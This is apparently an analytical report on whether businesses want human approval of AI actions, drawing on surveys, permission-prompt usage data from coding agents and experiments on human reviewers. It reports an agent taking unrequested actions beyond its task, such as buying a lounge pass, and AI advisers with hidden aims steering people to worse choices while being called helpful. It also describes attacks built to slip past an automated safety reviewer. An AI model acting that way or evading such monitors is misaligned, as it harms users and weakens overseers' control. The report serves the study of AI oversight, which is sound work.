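Suppose a parcel company lets AI approve expense claims under $50 without review, checks AI replies to customers only when the tool flags a problem, and has a lawyer approve every AI-drafted contract. The company would be counted in Roy's 22%, in the 30% in Gillespie's survey who step in only for high-stakes actions, and in G2's 77%. Its head of technology could also truthfully tell Zapier that some workflows will never need approval.

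Much of the apparent disagreement between surveys therefore comes from asking about different tasks. In Gillespie's survey, 79% of executives would let AI update a customer record without telling them first, and 60% would let it approve a budget item under $1,000. Gillespie concludes that most want a person involved when money is at stake, but the 60% figure suggests otherwise, at least for small sums. Roy found that companies most often automated financial transactions from end to end (36%). Roy explains that these decisions depend on numbers and that companies can usually reverse simple ones, for example by issuing a refund.

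Gillespie reports that 66% of companies base their approval policies on regulatory requirements, 52% on whether someone can undo the action, and 49% on the action's dollar value or business impact. This is close to what economic theory predicted, that companies would require approval for a short list of costly or irreversible actions, although 26% try to require it for everything they can.

Time explains another part of the difference. The 4% figure in Zapier's earlier survey comes from a question about whether approval would always be necessary everywhere. In the same survey, 71% chose human approval as a critical governance capability for 2026, ahead of error monitoring and audit logs, and 98% thought that some important workflows should never be fully automated. A manager can want approval steps this year and expect to remove most of them later. In G2's survey, 55% said they move to checking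 only exceptions or samples once the AI has proved reliable. If they do, some of the demand for approval steps will disappear as the tools improve.

Answers may also depend on the respondent's job. ISACA's respondents have to explain incidents to leadership and regulators, while people who run sales or operations have to deliver results. *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026), a March commentary in Fortune by a venture investor, describes a survey of 123 senior operators, meaning executives who run companies or departments. They wanted AI that carries out multi-step work by itself instead of making recommendations and waiting for a person. Some had given up on tools that "required too much pull and were not proactive enough".

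The same operators had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work or compliance, and compared AI to a capable intern who needs oversight. A tool could meet both wishes by starting work without being asked and stopping only before a step that could do damage. For example, it could notice an unpaid invoice, find the contract and draft a demand for payment, then wait for someone to approve sending it. These operators would probably pay for a tool with one well-placed approval step, but would resent having to approve ten.

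PwC's *Turning AI ambition into end-to-end reinvention* reports that only 37% of 767 US operations and supply chain leaders were comfortable letting AI agents run processes from end to end. Seniority may affect support for autonomy as much as department does. Gartner's *Survey Reveals 80% of CEOs Say AI Will Force Operational Capability Overhauls* (2026) describes chief executives as treating "autonomous business" as an immediate goal. Seven months earlier, Gartner's *Survey Finds Just 15% of IT Application Leaders Are Considering* (2025) found that few of the 360 managers in charge of business software were considering agents that need no human oversight.

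None of these surveys put the same question to compliance staff and operators in the same companies. Their jobs may shape their answers, but differences in the surveys' wording, date and sample could produce the same pattern.

### Sponsors and samples

Several sponsors have something to sell. Gillespie's article promotes a Zapier feature that pauses a workflow for human approval, but Zapier also earns money from workflows that run without a pause, so its bias could be for or against human review. G2 follows its findings with advice to software vendors, such as making human oversight a headline feature, and offers to produce similar research for them.

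Some of the operator survey's respondents who want more autonomous AI work for companies that sell it. Snyder reports in *Same scoreboard, new robots* that the respondents included people at Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Yen reports in *How Top Tech Operators Are Using AI To Transform Their Companies* that the fund behind the survey has stakes in AI toolmakers such as Lovable and Clay, and that more than 250 senior executives are investors in the fund.

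Samples can inflate the results too. Gillespie's survey was open only to executives at companies with a formal AI governance policy. Companies without a policy probably oversee AI less, so the share reporting at least some human approval, 85%, is likely too high for US business as a whole. The stated 4-point margin of error does not account for this.

G2's percentages come from AI analysis of interviews that lasted between 4 and 32 minutes, not from a questionnaire. The 77% is the share of interviews that the analysis placed in a category, and different categories could have produced a different number. The sales advice also misstates at least one result. In the results, 42% is the share who think autonomous agents are years away from core workflows, but the advice uses the same figure for the share who already let agents run such workflows unsupervised.

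Sponsors may also draw conclusions that their data cannot support. Gillespie argues that the 26% of companies that approve every feasible action get no better output than those that step in only for high-stakes work, but the survey did not measure output quality. It found that 49% of executives whose companies had suffered from unsupervised AI thought their workplace had too much oversight, compared with 9% of the rest. This may mean that heavy oversight fails, but it is just as likely that companies added checks after something went wrong and that the executives now find them excessive.

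*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) supports the basic finding with a survey of 1,435 German firms that was independent of vendors. A chief executive or other senior manager probably answered for most of the firms. Respondents read a description of work that an entry-level employee might do, then rated how important it would be that a person "critically reviewed" the AI's results. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 4.3 even for standardised tasks such as data maintenance and simple research.

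### Answers that cost nothing

That German average is so high that it is a poor guide to what firms would do. Rost and Stephany randomly gave half the managers a more complex task that required professional judgement. Those managers were much less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone, by 0.54 points, but their rating of the importance of human review was only 0.15 points higher. When nearly everyone already rates review as very important, the ratings don't show which firms would pay for it and which merely approve of it.

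Buyers might answer differently if survey questions included the price of human review. A manager who rated it five out of five might settle for checking a sample if told that full review would cost $10,000 a month.

Respondents also have a reason to overstate their oversight, since admitting that nobody checks the company's AI could embarrass the firm, even in an anonymous survey. Other answers suggest that the oversight companies report is often limited. Only 18% of the executives in HFS Research's survey said their leaders and teams could clearly see how AI reaches its decisions, and only 26% said human judgement ultimately prevails when it conflicts with the AI's recommendation. In ISACA's poll, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident.

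These gaps could mean that demand for review features is unmet, or that companies say they value oversight but won't spend much on it, and the surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

People's priorities can change once they have to choose. At the software company SAP, Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026), in *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*, first asked 22 professionals to rank principles for designing AI agents, and human control came top. They then showed 107 business users pairs of screens from an agent that helps load trucks, and asked which they preferred. Each screen combined three features at random:

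| Change to the screen | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Detailed status, next steps, reasoning and data sources, instead of a loading indicator | +38 percentage points |
| A warning on low-confidence recommendations | +22 points |
| A button to stop or pause the agent | +5 points, at the edge of statistical significance |

Users cared far more about information that would help them check the agent than about being able to interrupt it. This fits the idea that verification features are easier to sell than interruptions. However, the agent carries on unless someone presses the pause button, and the experiment did not test a screen that waited for the user's approval. None of the screens had a price.

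### The missing price of review

No published study seems to have measured what business buyers would pay for an approval step, an audit trail or a verification feature in an AI tool. A choice experiment could do it by asking buyers to choose between tools that differ in both features and price. Researchers estimate how much each feature and each extra dollar changes a tool's appeal, and then calculate

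value of a feature = effect of the feature ÷ effect of a $1 price cut

If an audit trail raised a tool's appeal by 0.6 and a $1 cut in the monthly price raised it by 0.05, the audit trail would be worth $12 a month to the average buyer. The same experiment could show whether buyers would pay less for a tool with an approval step because the step slows people down.

The existing studies do not measure how much business buyers would pay for human review. Von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, offered German radiologists hypothetical tools at different prices. The tools also varied in provider, application, quality and time saved, but not in oversight. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults what they would pay to have an AI agent do everyday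 and work tasks. Many wanted to keep the final say, but the study did not measure how much they would pay for that.

The closest evidence to a price comes from a game in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021). Participants were willing to pay an average of 1.77 game coins for AI financial advice with an explanation and 1.01 for advice without one, a premium of about 76%. However, how players spend game coins is a poor guide to what businesses would pay. An explanation can also make advice more persuasive without making errors easier to catch.

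Buyers who can choose a more accurate tool may value oversight less. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* found that patients were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a medical visit if a clinician was involved, and 33 points more likely if the AI performed better than a specialist. If business buyers think similarly, a vendor may win more customers by improving the model than by adding a reviewer.

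Answers about budgets offer some indirect evidence of demand for review features. In Zapier's 2025 survey, 57% of leaders expected to spend 10% to 25% of their AI budget on governance and compliance. For a company that spends $5 million on AI, that would be $500,000 to $1.25 million, enough to support a market. But these were forecasts, and the money might go to lawyers, training and staff as well as software. When Zapier asked what would most likely prompt more spending on AI, 54% chose productivity gains and only 12% chose a proven reduction in operating risk.

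Vendors may have little room to charge extra for review. G2's *Proof Before Premium* found that 66% of buyers would pay only a modest premium for AI of any kind, and 14% would pay none. The labour needed for review can also count against the product. Gartner's *Ditch the Full Autonomy Fantasy Before It Kills Your AI Agent Renewals* (2026) warns vendors that buyers are comparing the job cuts they expected with the human oversight the agents need. A company might therefore require human review when it buys a tool, then cite the cost of that review as a reason not to renew.

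## Usage data on permission prompts in coding agents

Vendors of coding agents can count every permission prompt and every answer, so their data show what users do with approval steps, while surveys record what managers say about them. Figures that Anthropic and Amazon published in 2026 show that users approve about 97% of prompts and that many arrange to see fewer of them. Users are much more likely to reject a plan for a whole task.

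### Four ways to handle an action

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs the tests, edits a file and runs the tests again, so if it has to ask each time, it interrupts the developer three times. The main products offer four ways to handle each action:

| Setting | What happens when the agent wants to run the tests | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Codex (OpenAI) | Kiro (Amazon) |
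|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The agent waits for the developer to agree | Manual mode | Default mode | Default prompts |
| Standing allow rule | The tests run if a rule covers the command | Allow rules | Prefix rules | Allow rules |
| Automated reviewer | A second AI system allows the command, blocks it or refers it to the developer | Auto mode | Auto-review | Approve for me |
| No checks | The tests run at once | Bypass permissions | Full Access | Trust all tools |

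In Manual mode, its strictest setting, Claude Code asks before most but not all actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. By default, it asks the user only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox.

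An allow rule can be as narrow as one test command, or it can be very broad. A rule for every command that starts with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. Developers and companies can also write deny rules, which in Claude Code block an action in every mode.

Claude Code also offers a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code, writes a plan, and normally waits for the user to approve it before editing anything. This approval covers the whole task.

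### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March the figure was 93%, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

Amazon's figures are almost the same. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) covers one week of interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line version. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. At those rates, 1,000 tool calls would produce 158 prompts and about five rejections.

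Most of the commands may be harmless, so these rates don't prove that users click without reading. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired or bored, approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, a higher share than people approve in Claude Code or Kiro. Anthropic measured attention more directly by planting a dangerous command in a trial with 1,053 paid testers.

The approval rate indicates how much reviewing users do for each rejection. If a user spends five seconds on each prompt and rejects 3% of them, they spend nearly three minutes reviewing prompts per rejection. That time is worth spending if the rejected command would have deleted a customer database, but not if it was just a clumsy way to list files. None of the three companies has reported what the rejected commands would have done.

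Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Part of the difference arises because choosing "No" in plan mode is also the usual way to ask for changes, so many of the rejected plans were probably sound drafts that the user wanted to improve. Developers who use plan mode have also usually chosen to review a plan first, whereas permission prompts appear whether or not users want them.

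Even so, a rejection rate of 39% shows that users don't approve everything an agent proposes. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes the goal and the approach in ordinary language. It also comes before the agent has done most of the work, so changing it wastes little work.

### How users avoid the prompts

The 97% figure covers only the prompts users still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Anthropic found that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

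Many of these rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have rules allowing any shell command and another 43% have rules allowing programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything a shell command can. It doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who has written a rule lets the agent do nearly anything without approval; otherwise, about a quarter of all users do.

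Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users at OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with "python". These users work for an AI company, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to be the main reason.

Other users turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with checks off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with "trust all tools" switched on. Both products had checks on by default, so these users chose to change them, which makes the figures better evidence of preferences than most usage data.

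The two shares are weaker evidence of recklessness because a developer can run an agent on a disposable virtual machine that holds no secrets and has no access to company systems. Turning off the checks there risks little, and neither company says how many of the sessions ran on such machines. The shares are also hard to compare because Kiro's comes from a single week and a different group of users.

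### Fewer interruptions with an automated reviewer

OpenAI reports that Codex stops to ask the user about 200 times less often with its automated reviewer than with manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and needed no approval in either mode. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user.

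The reduction in the example is therefore 240-fold, although the ratio depends on the work and the sandbox's settings. The baseline is a user who answers every prompt, so someone who had already allowed all Python commands would notice a smaller change.

Kiro's automated reviewer has a similar effect. Amazon staff tried it for two weeks before its November release. In a one-week sample, permission rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewer handled the rest, referring about 2% of those to the user. That is about six referrals per 1,000 actions, compared with 158 prompts in Kiro's earlier sample, though the users and the work may have differed.

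Automated review therefore removes nearly all the prompts that users were already approving. Buyers still get a check on the agent's actions, but a person no longer does it.

### From asking to not asking by default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the week of 23 March 2026. It started on the Team plan, and Enterprise and API customers were due to get it within days, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) announced it for the Pro plan for individuals. In early June, customers using Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud could also opt in, according to Anthropic (2026).

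During these months, auto mode was opt-in. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*, though users who had chosen another default could keep it. It remained opt-in on Enterprise plans, the API and third-party cloud platforms to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic said on 7 August that it planned to make auto mode the default for these customers "in the coming month".

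The switch to auto mode as the default came a little later, on 25 September for the outside clouds and 28 September for every plan and provider, according to the Claude Code changelog from Anthropic (2026). On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations.

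New Claude Code sessions for Enterprise users in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless the user or organisation has chosen otherwise. In organisations that use Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, named after the US health privacy law, sessions start in Manual mode, but developers can switch. Any Enterprise administrator can set a different default or turn auto mode off for the whole organisation.

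### What the Enterprise delay shows about buyers

Permission prompts remained the default for enterprise customers about six weeks longer than for individuals. Anthropic evidently expected large organisations to object if a security setting changed without warning. That is a sign of demand for notice and for control over the setting, not of demand for the prompts themselves. In August, administrators could already make auto mode the default or disable it.

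The delay had other possible causes. Anthropic had to coordinate with the cloud companies, and it was still charging Enterprise and API customers for the extra computing that automated review required. The changelog shows that it stopped charging for this by default on 19 September, nine days before the switch. Changing the default earlier could have raised customers' bills without their consent, which is a good reason to wait even if none of them cared about human review.

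Team plans also serve businesses, but they got auto mode first, in March, and got the new default in August at the same time as individual users. If business buyers in general had insisted on permission prompts, Anthropic would have had reason to treat Team customers more cautiously too.

The share of Enterprise administrators who have switched back to Manual mode would be much better evidence of demand, since they would have to override the default and accept slower work. Anthropic's announcements don't give that number. The HIPAA exception suggests that regulated customers are different, but it could reflect Anthropic's own legal caution as easily as requests from hospitals and health companies.

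Vendors also differ on who pays for automated review. Anthropic now absorbs the cost for most customers. Amazon charges Kiro users for actions sent to the reviewer, offers the feature only to paying users and leaves it off by default. Kiro's take-up could eventually show how much developers will pay to avoid interruptions, but the feature launched only on 10 November.

### Why three companies adopted auto mode

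Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, published on Anthropic's website. All three are customers Anthropic chose to feature, so the interviews can show why a business might adopt auto mode but not how many businesses think the same way.

| Company | Problem with the earlier choices | What one employee still checks by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Nuro, self-driving technology | Engineers hated the prompts, but skipping permissions was too dangerous for the company to approve | Code reviews that the agent writes for colleagues |
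| Gusto, software for small businesses | Repeated prompts slowed the team and pushed engineers towards turning checks off | Work on live infrastructure |
| Garner Health, healthcare technology | Staff had to maintain lists of approved commands by hand | Messages to other people |

Nuro provides the best evidence of demand because it spent its own engineering time on the problem. Before Anthropic released auto mode, Nuro engineer Kai Zhou began building a substitute. His tool used a small AI model to approve routine actions, which were about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out. Nuro clearly wanted a check that its security and legal staff could accept, but it did not want its engineers to perform that check on every action.

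Without automated review, agents' actions at Gusto often got no review at all. If frequent prompts lead engineers to bypass every check, a company may prefer an automated reviewer even if it believes an attentive person would do better. Gusto found in its own analysis that auto mode had denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, which at least shows that the reviewer was intervening.

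Employees kept checks on a short list of actions that could do serious damage or are hard to reverse, which is close to what economic theory predicted. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, verifies each action when an agent is working on live systems, and told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you’re still responsible for what happens." The engineers at Nuro and Garner were more concerned about an agent speaking to other people on their behalf. An unwanted email may do less damage than a deleted database, but nobody can unsend it, and the recipient will blame the person whose name is on it.

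Garner's experience also supports the prediction that records are easier to sell than approval steps. The company made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and gave up most of its permission prompts, partly because it had telemetry (automatic records of what the software does). Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, said that letting everyone build their own workflows without telemetry would be very dangerous.

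### What 203 developers said they approve

Vendors' figures show which button users pressed on permission prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents and asked how closely they looked before pressing it. The survey ran in August and September 2026. Of the respondents, 79% used Claude Code and 64% lived in the United States.

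About half the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who review finished code carefully evidently don't take the same care with permission prompts, perhaps because they can inspect a code change on the screen but have to predict what a command will do.

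Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of developers who often approved requests without studying them ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and outside tools. Approving a familiar command without studying it can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat the answers as reported habits rather than mistakes.

Developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported less careful approval than other developers for six of the seven types. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving coding agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents, which matters because heavy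 users could both hear about more incidents and become less careful.

Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave an agent, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security explained only 2%. This suggests that developers don't adjust their caution much to the stakes, so a company that wants tighter approval for risky work will probably have to set the rules itself.

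Developers reported their own behaviour, and the sample does not represent the whole profession. Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 responses they received, many because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast. The researchers also didn't ask about allow rules, so a developer who had already allowed routine commands might have been answering about a riskier set of prompts than one who had not.

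### When developers want to step in

Developers mostly intervene to correct an agent's direction. In the survey, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 51% because it had changed more than they had asked it to. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. This helps explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans and so few individual actions.

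Developers still want some approval steps. When asked where an agent should pause, 65% chose changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. An agent could meet both preferences by asking a few well-placed questions, without interrupting the rest of the work.

Experience seems to change how people supervise coding agents. According to Wu and colleagues, an Anthropic study from February 2026, based on millions of Claude Code sessions, found that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be monitoring the agent instead of approving its actions in advance, and 57% of the developers in the survey said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. They may also interrupt more because an agent that runs for longer gives them more occasions to do so. Monitoring requires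 someone to be watching, and no one is when Nuro's agents run experiments from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers into four overlapping groups:

| What developers wanted | Share of answers | What a vendor could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable work | 66% | A more capable model |
| Observable actions | 35% | A log of what the agent did and why |
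| Bounded access | 34% | Limits on files and data, approval for selected actions |
| Reversible changes | 19% | Saved versions and an undo function |

At least one of the last three appeared in 59% of the answers, so developers want more than a better model. Much of what they want would not interrupt them; a limit on access, for example, only has to be set once.

Developers asked for agents whose actions were easier to see in 35% of the answers, but only 20% of the developers reported logging or auditing those actions. Since audit trails mainly help the employer, demand for them is more likely to come from buyers than from developers.

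### Two comparisons from live use

To support the new default, Anthropic cites two comparisons of auto mode and manual approval in real work. Auto mode did better in both, but users chose their mode and Anthropic measured the results. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because customers whose agents run for hours use its models more.

Anthropic reports that at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. If time saved on permission prompts explained the whole increase, answering them would have taken a fifth of the working day, or 96 minutes out of eight hours. At ten seconds each, that would be 576 prompts a day, whereas Anthropic puts the number at "dozens or hundreds".

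A more plausible explanation is that auto mode lets people work differently. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and Zhou at Nuro often runs three or four sessions at once. But enthusiastic developers are probably more likely to adopt auto mode, and they might have produced more pull requests anyway. A count of pull requests also leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing them.

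Anthropic also compared harm in manually approved and auto mode sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, drawn only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of seven out of ten meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored seven or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

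This result is encouraging for auto mode, but differences in the work could produce the same gap. Suppose that, in both modes, serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions involving live systems and in 1% of the others. If 59% of the manual sessions but only 16% of the auto mode sessions involved live systems, the overall rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though neither mode was safer. Users who return to manual checks for live infrastructure, as Kunsman does, would push the figures in this direction. The imbalance would have to be large to account for the whole gap, so auto mode may well be responsible for part of it.

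The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If its systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse.

Random assignment would best separate the effect of auto mode from the effect of who chooses to use it. An easier test would be to compare the same users' sessions before and after 14 August, when the default changed and many users moved to auto mode without having chosen it. This would remove much of the difference between eager adopters and everyone else.

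## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

Experimenters test how well users check permission prompts by planting an error and counting how many people stop it, because approval rates alone don't measure this. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the prompts in a coding study, about one person in seven stopped them.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran in either case.

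The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
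| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, human prompts would have added very little as a second check alongside an automated reviewer. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people too. A person who saw only the few actions that an automated reviewer referred might do better, but the study did not test that arrangement.

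Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but it could also reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through them fastest.

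Even early in a session, testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue also can't be the main problem, and shorter sessions would have helped only a little.

### False alarms and low stakes

The catch rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and a developer who could lose a customer database has more reason to read the prompt. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and harmful commands in real work are often less obvious than the planted ones.

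A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer who blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but make the agent useless. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in this study. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code users do with prompts in general, they were four to five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, so they were paying some attention. After 50 prompts, when they caught 5% of dangerous commands, they would have done barely better than refusing at random.

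The same gap affects the case for auto mode. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a week, ten of them dangerous. Auto mode would stop about nine. If it also blocked 1% of the harmless actions, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms; at 0.1%, about 100. A false alarm from auto mode is less disruptive than a prompt, because the agent usually finds another route by itself, but a buyer would still want to know which rate is closer to the actual one.

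Auto mode's high catch rate probably doesn't depend on the planted commands being easy to catch. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks designed to get past the reviewer. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and only about 6% of the necessary ones.

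This group did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because its task was easier. Participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Some of the unrequested actions were also arguably helpful. Nearly nine in ten participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they blocked 68% of the other unrequested actions. People can evidently tell good actions from bad ones when bad ones are common and the prompt explains what will happen. With a coding agent, bad actions are usually rare and the prompts usually don't explain what will happen.

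### Checking finished work

Programmers often approve a command quickly because they expect to examine the code later. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested that later check by asking 36 people who knew Python to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants knew in advance that the checks covered only basic functions.

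The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the error, ranging from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. It also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

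In 79% of the tasks in which participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. A buyer therefore learns little from asking reviewers how confident they are.

Buyers may also misread activity logs. Participants who resolved a defect spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, probably because they were reading or thinking. An employer who used an audit trail to reward busy reviewers could therefore reward those who miss defects.

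*Looks Fine to Me* mostly tested people with intermediate skills. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, so they finished less, and an employer that measures only completed work would prefer the people who checked less.

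### Doctors who trust the software too little or too much

Radiologists made the opposite mistake in an experiment by Alex Moehring and colleagues. They received predictions from an AI that outperformed two-thirds of them, but their average performance did not improve. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) reports that they frequently overrode the AI's confident predictions. According to Wharton, they gave its predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, even though its predictions were often based on the same information they had.

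An approval step could therefore make results worse if the reviewer rejects correct output. The experiment measured overall performance and did not plant errors, so it has no detection rate to compare with the others.

In an older study described by The Transmitter, 50 professional mammography readers examined cases with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers caught fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six is a small group, but the result suggests that automation bias may not be limited to novices.

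None of these experiments put a doctor's licence at risk, and none tested lawyers or auditors. They therefore don't show whether professional accountability makes people check more carefully.

### Experts who adopt the agent's opinion

Much professional work involves choices with more than one reasonable answer, so a reviewer looking for errors may find nothing wrong with the AI's choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026) describes a randomised trial of who makes such choices in practice.

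In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect, worked with Claude Code for about an hour. Each had to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme for farms. To do so, they made four choices about method, such as whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip secretly decided which option each person's agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option and did not falsify data.

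In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used coin flips to set which option an agent favoured. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it. The coin flip on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more popular answer. An approval step at the end would have come after the agent had already influenced most of the analysis.

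Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In 39% of the choices, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A reviewer's written justification is therefore weak evidence of independent judgement.

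Both options were defensible, so the 86% measures deference to the agent, not missed errors. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. A manager might accept some loss of independence for these gains.

The trial used one task with invented data, in a field new to the participants, and the agent had instructions to take a side. But agents may have preferences even without such instructions. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many companies use the same agent, their supposedly independent analyses could all lean the same way.

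People may also follow bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 participants, not recruited as professionals, in which some AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. In financial decisions, these advisers raised the share of participants who preferred the worse options by up to 38 percentage points, yet between 79% and 87% of participants still called them helpful.

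### Designs meant to improve detection

Few of the usual suggestions for improving human review have strong experimental support so far:

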